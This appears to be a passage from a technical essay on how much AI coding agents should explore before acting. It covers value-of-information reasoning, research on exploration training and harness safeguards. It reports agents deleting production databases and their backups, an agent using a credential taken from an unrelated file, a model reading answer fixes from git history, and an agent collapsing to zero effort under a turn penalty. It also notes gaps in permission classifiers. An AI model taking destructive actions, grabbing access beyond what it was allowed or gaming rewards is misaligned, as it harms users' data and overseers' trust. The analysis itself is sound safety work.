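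Here is an example with invented numbers. One agent is about to write `seconds_left`, a helper function for the weather service. There is a 30% chance that the project already has one, and a duplicate would eventually waste $5 of somebody's time. Another agent is about to delete a database that looks abandoned. There is a 1% chance that the company still needs it, and losing it would cost $500,000. If the helper already exists, or the database is still needed, a search has an 80% chance of revealing that.

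The first search for the function is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $5 = $1.20, and the first check on the database is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $4,000. If a search finds nothing, the chance that there is something to find falls to

p′ = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For the function, this is 0.06/0.76, or about 8%, so a second search is worth much less than the first:

| Search | Value for the helper function | Value for the database |
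|---|---|---|
| First | $1.20 | $4,000 |
| Second | $0.32 | $806 |
| Third | $0.07 | $162 |
| Fourth | $0.01 | $32 |

If a search costs 10 cents, the agent should search for the function twice, then write it if neither search finds it. For the database, three checks are worth making even at $50 each, perhaps by an engineer. At 10 cents each, seven would be worth making, only five more than for the function, although the possible loss is 100,000 times as large. A large possible loss is mainly a reason to use better and more expensive checks, such as asking the database's owner.

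The table also depends on each search having an independent chance of finding the thing. Repeating the same search adds nothing, and a similar search will often miss the same things.

### Losses that can't be undone

If a tested backup reduced the cost of a wrong deletion in the database example to $2,000 in restoration work, the first check would be worth only $16, and a $50 check would cost more than it was worth. Money can therefore be better spent on a backup than on more checking, provided that the backup survives the deletion. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the deletions removed backups along with the data.

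Irreversibility also affects when an agent can usefully learn what already exists. If an agent writes a duplicate rate limiter in its own copy of the code, a reviewer may point out the first one, and the agent can throw its version away. But an agent has to do all its checking before it permanently deletes a database, because finding out afterward that the data mattered doesn't help. Waiting keeps both options open, since the agent can still delete the database later.

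### Agents that don't know the odds

In practice, an agent has to estimate p. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could weigh its chance of being right against the downside of checking. In one puzzle, a prize is in one of three boxes. The agent can guess a box immediately or check one first, but each check shrinks the prize by a known factor. If a check halves the prize and the agent is already 90% sure, it should guess, because checking would leave it with at most half the prize.

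When the prompt included the odds for each box, the model followed the researchers' strategy in 94% of puzzles, compared with 23% without them. This gap is unsurprising, since an agent can't calculate with odds it doesn't have. But the model followed the strategy in only 20% of puzzles when it had the odds and didn't reason step by step, so it needed both the odds and the reasoning. The strategy, as stated in the paper, is only approximately optimal. It tells the agent to check whenever no box's probability is above the shrinking factor. With odds of 40%, 30% and 30% and a factor of one half, the agent would therefore check first and win 0.35 of the prize on average, while guessing immediately would win 0.40.

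In a second task, closer to an agent's ordinary work, the model had to load a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code on a guess. Without being told how likely each format was, it always ran a test first, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. When it was given rough odds estimated from the file's name, its choices depended on the penalties, but the average reward rose only from 0.229 to 0.240.

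This model looked first whatever the price, which is the opposite of the habit that causes most of the trouble in earlier sections. A fixed rule would have a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues propose giving an agent a set number of steps to explore before it receives its task, after which it summarizes what it found. But an agent that doesn't know its task can't know the stakes, so it would explore equally long before writing `seconds_left` and before deleting a database. (The next section covers cases in which a brief exploration does harm.)

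Some systems have an agent ask the user a question whenever its confidence falls below a set level. A fixed threshold also ignores the stakes, because 90% confidence is enough for a function's name but far too little for a deletion. *Value of Information* (2026) applies Howard's idea by having the agent ask when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden on the user.

### What people have left in place

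Looking can also help an agent work out what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people who live or work somewhere have already arranged it to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence about what they would not want an agent to disturb.

The main example in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" is a robot in a room with a vase. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase, which stands on the shortest path. A robot that follows only the instruction takes that path and breaks the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

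To formalize this, Shah and colleagues describe Alice's preferences by a set of weights θ on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each θ, the robot works out how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum covers every possible history τ of Alice's actions that ends in s₀. The robot infers the preferences θ that make s₀ most likely, then acts on a weighted sum of those preferences and its instructions.

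The longer something fragile has survived, the stronger the evidence that someone has been careful with it. As an invented example, suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day and a careful person never breaks it. If we start with even odds that Alice is careful, finding the vase intact after one day raises the probability to 53%, and finding it intact after thirty days raises it to 96%.

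Under this argument, an agent can still change some things. In one of the simulated rooms, a toy train runs on a track and needs a new battery to keep going. The robot's instructions mentioned only the door, but it inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it delivered the next battery. A robot penalized for any change did not deliver the battery. In another room, that robot broke the train to stop it from moving.

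An agent could reason about code in a similar way. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses the example of a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it. A 160-line `throttle.py` that several engineers have revised over two years also took deliberate effort. Under the earlier rule, signs of effort and recent use raise p. If a database contains a customer request from this morning, the agent needs no further search to decide against deleting the database.

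However, a thing's survival does not always show whether people want it, because it may never have needed protection. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Similarly, a database that nobody has opened for two years could be rubbish or the company's tax records.

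Existing things can also be accidents. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An agent that took the mess for Bob's preference would preserve it. The duplicate resources in the DataTalks.Club account were also part of the existing state, but Claude had created them by mistake that same evening. Every bug an agent has to fix is part of the existing state too. Creation dates and project history can help separate what people built on purpose from what came about by accident. Shah and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask when the wishes it has inferred conflict with the task.

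*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a different reason for care, which is that a later task may need what the agent destroys now. This reason applies even if nobody chose to keep the thing, so it could protect the distant vase, but it could also protect Bob's mess.

These experiments used small simulated worlds in which the robot knew exactly how everything worked. Lindner and colleagues replaced some of that knowledge with learned models and applied the idea to simulated robots. Neither study tested language models, so the idea is plausible for coding agents and cloud accounts but lacks direct evidence.

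### What reading costs

When an agent reads a file, the text stays in the prompt, so the provider charges for it again at every later step. Providers store processed text and charge much less to reuse it, but the charges add up. If each reuse costs a tenth as much as the first reading, a file opened with 40 steps left ends up costing five times its initial price. Reading is therefore most expensive early in a run, which is when an agent would survey what already exists.

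Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, measured rereading over ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Of 993 million tokens, 94.8% were repeated readings of stored text. The stored text per step grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task, so most of what the model reread during a task was left over from earlier ones. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task with an empty history would have cut energy use by about 60%. But their calculation holds everything else fixed, so it seems to leave out the reading an agent would have to repeat without that history.

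Estimates of how much of an agent's work is looking depend on what is counted. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that commands for reading and searching files used 76.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokens in a basic harness. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model in a different harness and classified 30.4% of its steps as exploration. The second figure is lower partly because it counts steps instead of tokens and leaves out the reading that agents do while fixing and testing.

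These amounts are small in dollars. Wang and colleagues' agent spent an average of 50 cents on each bug. An extra survey that doubled the bill would be well worth the money before a risky deletion, but the second search for `seconds_left` was worth less than the extra 50 cents.

Agents are also bad at estimating c. Bai and colleagues let eight models inspect a project and then asked them to predict how many tokens they would need for a task. All eight tended to guess too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39. A prediction by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about a third as much as doing the task.

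### When more reading is a bad sign

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares ten coding agents and reports that each model usually has a "tipping point" beyond which opening more files signals struggle. If so, a harness could watch for it. But the paper gives no number of files, and its supporting chart shows how many files the agents changed, not how many they opened. A bug that requires changes to six files is probably harder than one that requires a change to one, however much the agent reads.

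Other results in the same study favor reading. Successful runs spent a larger share of their actions browsing than failed ones did. Claude 4 solved the most tasks (59.0%) and also stood out most for reading one file after another.

Testing whether reading itself does harm requires separating it from the difficulty of the task. Bai and colleagues did this by running each model four times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ranking the four runs by cost. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the more expensive runs, the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

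This seems to conflict with Mehtiyev and Assunção's finding, described earlier, that successful runs were longer than failed runs on the same task, but their comparison mixed stronger and weaker agents. When Bai and colleagues compared each agent with itself, most of the advantage of longer runs disappeared.

Even this comparison doesn't show that the extra reading caused any failures. An agent that has misunderstood a bug may keep rereading the same files because it is stuck, and stopping it sooner would save money without fixing the bug. Some rereading is also sensible, such as after an edit or after the harness has compacted the history.

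Wang and colleagues come closer to testing cause and effect, because they changed what an agent read and kept its model and tasks the same. In their system, SWE-Pruner, the agent can attach a question to a reading command, such as how the project handles authentication. A small second model then removes the lines that don't seem relevant before the agent sees the output. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

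| Model | Tokens per task | Steps per task | Tasks solved (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 911,000 | 51.0 | 353 |
| The same, with SWE-Pruner | 701,000 | 41.7 | 360 |
| GLM 4.6 | 791,000 | 49.3 | 277 |
| The same, with SWE-Pruner | 488,000 | 36.6 | 283 |

Wang and colleagues describe the higher success rates as an improvement, but gains of seven and six tasks could easily be due to chance. The savings are much clearer, as the agents could do without much of the text their searches returned, with no visible loss of accuracy. This doesn't mean they could have skipped the searches, because the filter worked on files the agents had already chosen to open.

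In a separate test, agents answered questions about three projects. With the filter, GLM 4.6 used 29% to 54% fewer tokens but took 29% to 41% more steps, and Wang and colleagues found that it tended to explore more files before answering. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent should search more when each search uses fewer tokens, but the answers were no better.

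## How training weakens or strengthens exploration

How much an agent explores also depends on what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, so reading earns credit only if it makes success more likely. Ye and colleagues see this as a source of premature exploitation, the tendency to act on prior knowledge too soon. They say such an agent either tries things aimlessly or confidently follows a poorly informed plan. It may also misunderstand how a tool works in its environment, which leads to further errors.

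### What a reward for finishing teaches

Much of the research on this problem uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt i receives reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

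Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to add a daily limit to the weather service, and four pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −1. In one passing attempt, the agent read `throttle.py` and called its counting function. In another, it wrote its own counting function without opening the file. Training reinforces both attempts equally. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even if the agent explored differently in each attempt.

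A reward for finishing can still teach an agent to search, since it can't fix a bug without finding it. But the reward gives no credit for learning more than the task needs. If the training environments resemble each other, the agent can also succeed by learning what they usually contain. (The explanation proposed earlier for action bias is similar.)

### Finishing tasks without knowing the environment

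*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures success and knowledge separately with a method called Task2Quiz. Agents first carry out tasks in a text game, typing commands to move between rooms, pick up objects and unlock doors. Then they answer questions about the game's world. The benchmark has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. Each environment's tasks together cover all its reachable rooms and objects.

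A program writes the questions from the game's internal records. They ask where an object is, whether two rooms connect, which direction one room is from another, which key fits a lock, and what state an object is in. An agent can discover that a box is locked only by trying to open it, so the last type depends on whether the agent tested things. Without special memory tools, the models scored as follows:

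| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Location | Connectivity | Object properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75% | 50.23% | 62.52% | 51.66% | 35.93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84% | 54.25% | 68.41% | 59.48% | 27.58% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16% | 52.41% | 62.85% | 56.40% | 35.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38% | 58.55% | 63.38% | 69.87% | 43.65% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed half as many and had the highest score. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of understanding, and that agents understand little mainly because they explore too little.

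The scoring weakens both conclusions. The correct response is "non-answerable" whenever an agent never saw the evidence for an answer, so an agent that stayed in the first room could score close to 100% by giving that response to almost every question. Qwen3-32B probably saw less of each environment, so it could earn more points this way. It leads GPT-5.1 by 18 points on connectivity questions and 13 on direction questions, the two types for which Liu and colleagues found that models often earned credit by answering "non-answerable". On location questions it leads by less than one point. The quiz therefore measures how well an agent distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't, more than how much it has learned.

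This makes the low scores on object properties more informative. An agent isn't penalized for failing to explore if it admits it, yet models did badly on these questions whether or not they had seen the evidence. When they hadn't seen it, a wrong answer means the agent made a claim about something it hadn't checked, such as a lock it had never tried. The study doesn't show that training caused this, because it only tested models that were already trained.

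### Counting what an agent discovers

Ye and colleagues measure exploration directly. For each environment, a program lists M checkpoints, which are facts that a good explorer should discover. They include places, objects and possible actions, such as opening a drawer or cooling something in a fridge. If τ is the trajectory of a run, its exploration checkpoint coverage is

ECC(τ) = (1/M) × Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

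where 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if the agent reached, observed or verified checkpoint cᵢ, and 0 otherwise. An agent that covers 7 of 20 checkpoints scores 35%.

The researchers used three text games: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (making items from recipes that the agent has to discover). They told each agent to explore for up to 100 steps, without giving it a task. They then gave its findings to a second agent, always the original Qwen3-4B, and measured the change in that agent's success on tasks:

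| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the second agent's success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| The same, trained on tasks only | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| The same, trained on tasks only | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks alone reduced coverage by about ten points in both models. In one bedroom, a model trained this way read the opening description, typed "done", and wrote in its summary that it needed to explore the environment.

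The drop may have occurred because training made the models worse at exploring, or because it left them unprepared for a prompt that contains no task, since every training prompt contained one. The early exits fit the second explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's average run in ScienceWorld fell from 63.4 steps to 7.4 after training. But Qwen3-4B's average run in ALFWorld rose from 19.2 steps to 35.5, and it still covered slightly less.

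When each game is counted separately, the second agent did worse with a survey than without one in all 16 cases where explorers covered less than 40% of the checkpoints, and better in all five cases where they covered more than half. Those five cases all came from GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the benefit may come from stronger models writing better summaries.

In another test, on ALFWorld, Ye and colleagues limited exploration to ten steps. The explorer's findings then lowered the second agent's success, even when the explorer had been through their exploration training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to noise from insufficient exploration. The second agent may also have trusted an incomplete account too much. Agents in RepoReuse seemed to do the same when a list of their own functions led them to read less of the library.

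### Rewarding exploration

Ye and colleagues trained agents to explore by rewarding coverage. In an exploration run, the agent has no task, and GRPO compares each attempt's coverage with the group's average, just as it compares success in task runs. The main version of the training uses five task runs for every exploration run.

They combine this training with the procedure mentioned in the previous section, which they call explore-then-act. Once the agent has explored and receives its task g, its summary K of what it found is part of the prompt, and it draws each action from

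aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g, K)

Averaged over the three games, Qwen3-4B completed these shares of its tasks:

| Training | Acting immediately | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Five task runs per exploration run | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training helped even without a separate exploration phase, although it included a sixth fewer task runs. Exploration training alone doubled the model's success without rewarding it for finishing tasks, perhaps because the model learned which commands work. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with success rising from 68.4% after task-only training to 70.9% after mixed training and 73.1% with exploration first.

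The gain from mixed training varied by environment. When Qwen3-4B acted immediately, its success rose from 84.6% to 90.5% in ALFWorld and from 82.2% to 85.9% in TextCraft, but only from 54.9% to 55.2% in ScienceWorld. Ye and colleagues chose the 5:1 ratio because it did best of six mixtures in ALFWorld, so the ALFWorld result may somewhat overstate the gain. Ratios of 3:1 and 10:1 also beat task-only training there, while mixtures with more exploration than task runs did worse when the agent acted immediately. Some exploration in training seems to help, but the best amount could easily differ in other environments.

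Exploring first also gives the agent more steps in the environment. Those extra steps can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on tasks got an exploration phase too and did no better. But the comparison doesn't show that exploring is a better use of those steps than a second attempt at the task. Exploring everything in advance would be impractical in a million-line repository. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are often too large to explore fully and suggest tailoring exploration to the task.

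The best evidence about premature exploitation comes from altered versions of ALFWorld. Ye and colleagues moved objects, closed containers that had been open, and added similar-looking distractors. An agent that relies on remembered layouts should perform worse after such changes, and the model trained only on tasks did much worse. The model with mixed training had the smallest drop in performance when it explored first.

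Coding agents also rely on familiarity. As an earlier section described, they solved fewer tasks when well-known repositories were disguised. In that experiment, from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored more than other models even in the original repositories, and it kept a larger share of its success in the disguised ones. It used many more tokens in doing so.

### Ability and habit

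The coverage scores come from agents that were explicitly told to understand the environment fully and not to assume how any action behaves. Coverage therefore measures how well an agent explores when instructed to. An engineer who asks for rate limiting usually gives no such instructions, so whether the agent explores without them matters more in everyday work.

Ye and colleagues provide a little evidence about this habit, from failed runs in which the agent had only a task:

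| Behavior in failed runs | Trained on tasks only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | 63.4% | 24.9% |
| Information seeking | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| Recovery from errors | 0.0% | 20.1% |

Some of the exploration training therefore carried over to ordinary tasks. But the two agents failed different sets of tasks, and even after mixed training, agents rarely sought information in these runs.

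Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without this training. In ScienceWorld, it covered 89.3% and Llama 3.1 8B covered 33.7%, though both used nearly all of their 100 steps, so the difference was not only persistence. The study doesn't explain where Claude's ability came from.

Inability to explore is an unlikely explanation for the failures in earlier sections, given how capable the models were. The agents that deleted the PocketOS volume and emptied a website's database used later Claude models, which could surely have looked up what a volume was for. They may have been too confident to check, or their training may have favored finishing quickly. Experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters can't settle which explanation is right, because those models lacked the ability to explore as well as the habit.

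A better test for strong models would compare coverage with and without instructions to explore. In the run without those instructions, researchers would count only the task-relevant checkpoints that the agent verified before its first state-changing action. A large gap between the two runs would indicate a problem of habit, which better prompts might fix more easily than new training.

### Paying agents to search in real repositories

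Several studies from 2026 trained agents on actual code. The simplest approach pays the agent for searching before it edits. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 design successive rounds of training for smaller models. The final reward for software tasks was

r = 1.0 × CR + 0.1 × IF + 0.1 × SBE + 0.15 × ETT

where CR is correctness on hidden tests, IF is a score for following instructions, SBE rewards searching before editing, and ETT rewards testing after editing. The last two weights differ for a reason. With equal weights, an agent that searched but didn't test earned as much as one that tested but didn't search, and GRPO learns nothing from ties.

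Success on 77 held-out tasks rose from 33.33% to 36.30% when the search and test rewards were added. The same revision also changed how the training scored correctness and which groups of attempts it discarded, so it's unclear how much the search reward contributed.

Other reward designs also encourage agents to look before acting. Oderinwale proposes adding 0.10 points for at least two searches or reads before the first edit and subtracting 0.05 for none, but reports no training with this scheme. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) describes training for code search that subtracts 0.5 from the reward if a run never searches or never submits an answer. *Antares* (2026), a system for finding security flaws, gives credit for gathering evidence before answering. If a reward only counts searches or reads, an agent could earn it by opening any two files, so training also needs to reward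 what the agent finds.

Charging for steps is riskier than paying for searches. In one branch of EvoTrainer's training, for a smaller model, the reward for correctness was multiplied by

1 − 0.3 × (turns used / maximum turns)

to discourage very long runs. Within 150 training steps, the agent had stopped working on the tasks:

| Training step | Average turns per run | Tasks solved | Average correctness reward |
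|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 21.3% | 0.537 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 18.0% | 0.572 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.3% | 0.531 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.495 |

The last column suggests why. The correctness reward gave partial credit, and the agent still received most of it when it solved nothing. If the maximum were 100 turns, a typical run would have earned about 0.48 at the start of training and 0.49 at the end, so giving up immediately would have earned slightly more reward than trying. A second branch with a different form of partial credit collapsed in the same way, but a branch without the penalty for turns did not.

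Training can also remove an agent's reason to look in a particular place. An early EvoTrainer model appeared to solve 48.80% of its tasks, but it was reading the correct fixes in the project's Git history. After Chen, Shi and colleagues blocked access to that history, the figure was 31.04%. Blocking it was necessary, but an agent can't learn to check the history if checking never helps during training. In FixedBench, that check would have shown that the bug was already fixed. If other developers also block access to the history, that may partly explain why agents often skip the check, though nobody seems to have tested this.

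### Rewarding agents for finding the right files

In *SWE-Ladder* (2026), GRPO training that rewarded only the final test result only slightly improved a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.6% to 10.4%, a difference of four tasks out of 500, while the share of runs in which it reproduced the bug fell from 59.4% to 48.6%. Its runs grew from 26.5 steps to 82.9, whereas runs in the text games had often become shorter. After training, only 36.0% of runs finished within the limits.

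SWE-Ladder adds a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model that sees part of the known fix. Training pushes the agent toward the choices the teacher would make. At first the teacher sees only which files and lines the fix changed, so the agent learns where to look. The teacher later sees the tests that expose the bug, and finally the fix itself. The agent's success rate rose to 16.4%, and its average run took 19.3 steps. The rate was only 11.4% when the stages were reversed and 11.2% when the first was left out. It was 12.4% when the teacher saw the whole fix from the start, perhaps because this encouraged the agent to edit when it should have been searching.

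The agent's score for locating code rose from 33.6% to 52.0%, but this score counts the correct files the agent edited, not the ones it read. The results also come from one small model, without repeated training runs.

Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, trained models only to search. The agent explores a repository through a command line and submits a list of files, modules and functions. Its reward is the sum of three F1 scores, one for each kind of item, where F1 combines precision and recall:

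F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 68.57% for files and 40.32% for functions. RepoNavigator, an earlier search system more than twice that size, scored 67.75% and 34.09%. The correct answers are the places the human fix changed, so this reward penalizes an agent for listing a file it should read but not edit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *CodeGrep* by adding files that agents in 67,074 earlier runs had opened and then reasoned about, unless a language model judged them irrelevant. Their trained search agent passes a list of files to a separate coding agent, which receives no training. The coding agent solved 27.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the list and 25.8% without it, a gain of six tasks that could be chance. On the tasks it solved, it used 15% fewer rounds and 19% fewer tokens.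 A list from a simple keyword search raised its token use by 21% and slightly lowered its success rate.

CodeGrep's training favors precision over recall, on the grounds that irrelevant files distract the coding agent, which can usually find a missing file by itself. The final version had 67.7% precision but only 43.5% recall, slightly below the 46.8% recall of a standard search tool that needed no such training. Favoring precision may work well for fixing bugs, because a failing test shows the agent that something is missing. It works less well for avoiding duplicates, because an agent that misses an existing rate limiter, for example, gets no failing test and so has no reason to keep looking.

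Researchers can also reward useful exploration one step at a time. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a model to label each proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy before the agent takes it. The model replaces noisy actions and keeps exploratory ones, so the agent can still take actions that only reduce uncertainty. Agents trained on successful runs corrected in this way scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher on web search, command-line and software tasks than agents trained on their own successful runs. The corrections probably account for some of that gain, so we can't tell how much keeping the exploratory actions helped.

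Step-by-step guidance doesn't always help. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), a trained model scored possible actions and chose among them for an agent built on GPT-5 mini. The average run fell from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but the agent solved 51 of 100 tasks instead of 57. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that the shorter search was better.

*SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) describes training that rewards correct answers to questions about a repository, which is closer to the idea behind Task2Quiz. An agent trained this way might learn more about a project than any one bug fix requires, but it would still need to use that knowledge when writing code. Training could target this directly by rewarding the agent for reusing existing functions, and RepoReuse already lists the ones that a good solution calls. The reward would have to accept other good solutions too,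 or the agent might learn to call functions it doesn't need.

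## Harness rules and tools that make agents look first

Anyone who runs an agent can change its harness, the software around the model, but only the model's developer can change its training. A harness can refuse an edit, withhold a tool, or show the agent information when it needs it. Some of these measures stop a harmful action whatever the model does, while others only make looking easier, and the agent still has to use what it finds.

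### Refusing to edit an unread file

Claude Code has a read-before-edit rule. If the agent tries to edit a file that it hasn't read in the current conversation, the harness refuses until the agent reads it. According to Anthropic, a read doesn't count if the harness cut it short because the file was too long. Printing the file with a shell command counts, and so does searching that one file for a word, as long as the search prints some of the file's text.

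The agent must also quote the passage it wants to replace, character for character, so an edit based on a guess at the file's contents will usually fail. In its reconstruction of an older version of the tools, Southbridge Research describes a similar check on replacing whole files. That check would have stopped the agent that was about to overwrite `throttle.py` with a new rate limiter.

An agent can satisfy the rule with just a single line of search results or a read from several hours earlier. In the Claude Code logs from March 2026 described above, a third of the edits were to files the agent had not recently read. The rule presumably allowed these edits because the agent had opened the files earlier in the session.

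Anthropic has also loosened the rule. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must always read a file before editing it, but newer models can edit an unread file if they could have read it without asking the user. They still have to quote the old passage exactly. The stale-edit check described earlier now also allows an edit to a changed file if the quoted passage still matches. This fits Anthropic's view, set out elsewhere, that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own" and that those assumptions go stale as models improve.

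Even the strict version can't prevent a duplicate. Suppose the agent puts its rate limiter in a new file, `limits.py`. The rule doesn't apply because there is nothing to read yet. If the agent adds the limiter to the accounts file instead, it has to read that file first, but the file may not mention `throttle.py`. The rule covers only the file the agent changes, and the code being duplicated is usually in another file.

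### Planning before editing

Many coding tools have a planning mode, which the user switches on before the work starts. In this mode, the agent can explore but not edit, and it has to write a plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to skip permission checks.

A planning mode is not always read-only. Claude Code's plan mode still allows shell commands, and by default a second model, the classifier, decides which ones can run. It might well approve a command like `prisma migrate diff`, the comparison that emptied a website's database. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a stricter design, in which the agent loses its terminal and editing tools but keeps every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol. Some of those tools may be able to write to a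 database.

Planning mode also doesn't make the agent check what already exists. The agent could open one file and write a plan for a second rate limiter. But a person can read the plan and point out that the project already has one before the agent writes any code. This works only if that person knows the project, and the engineer in the weather example, who joined last month, may not. A plan that listed the agent's searches and their results would be easier for a newcomer to check.

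### Previews and approval

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees the command before it runs, but may not see what it will affect. For example, `terraform destroy` looks the same whichever state file is in the folder.

A preview can fill that gap, as a Terraform plan would have at DataTalks.Club. But a preview is only as complete as the records behind it, and it only helps if somebody reads it. Asking the user for approval is even less effective against duplicates. When the agent asks to create `limits.py`, the user sees sensible new code and can't tell from the request that `throttle.py` already does the same job.

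People also get tired of approving things. Claude Code's auto mode removes most prompts and has a classifier review actions instead. Most sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans now start in this mode. By default, the classifier blocks `terraform destroy`, production migrations, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks deleting a stateful resource (one that holds data, such as a database) if Claude didn't create it in the session and the user didn't name it.

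That last rule is good because it doesn't depend on where the agent thinks it is. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, so the rule didn't apply to it, but the agent hadn't created the volume it deleted, and Crane's account doesn't suggest that anyone had named that volume.

Additions get past auto mode's classifier more easily than destructive changes. A plan that creates a second copy of every server destroys nothing, so the classifier would block it only if it recognized the plan as a production deployment or the team had marked that infrastructure as protected. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although asking the engineer is often the easiest way to learn what exists. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

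### Credentials that cannot delete

A team can also put the limit outside the harness by giving the agent an account without permission to delete anything. The cloud service then rejects every deletion the agent attempts, even if the agent treats production as staging.

Rules about particular commands are weaker. Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off all permission prompts. But a rule against `terraform destroy` doesn't cover a script that deletes the same database by sending a request directly to the cloud provider.

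A restricted account doesn't limit an agent that finds credentials with more permissions. The PocketOS agent took its token from an unrelated file, so a team also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. An account that can't delete a database may still be able to overwrite its rows, and it can create duplicates that somebody else has to remove.

### Indexes and maps of the code

None of these rules helps an agent find `throttle.py`. The agent has to search for it, and a text search for "rate limit" misses it. Text search can also fail in less obvious ways. Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code returned "No files found" for an invalid search pattern, even when the text was there. It now returns an error.

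A code index is a database that software builds from the repository in advance. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested one in SuperCoder, a coding agent made by their company, SuperAGI. One part of the index finds code similar in meaning to the query, another finds exact words, and the third records which functions call which. The agent has one tool for searching the index and another for listing a function's callers and the functions it calls.

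The researchers ran SuperCoder with and without those two tools and changed nothing else. They also ran OpenCode, another agent, which relies on text search. All three used Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, three times each:

| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Runs with a correct file among the first five reached | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
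| Turns per task | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Model cost per task | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |
| Model cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

A file counts as correct here if the human fix changed it. Adding the index produced a statistically significant gain in solved tasks (p = 0.003) and didn't make the agent more expensive to run. The reported costs cover calls to the model, so they seem to leave out building and hosting the index.

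Without its index, SuperCoder was much worse than OpenCode at finding files, although both could search text. Part of the index's benefit may therefore have come from making up for a weakness in SuperCoder. With the index, SuperCoder's solve rate was about five points higher than OpenCode's, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.087). A team whose agent already searches competently should expect this smaller gain.

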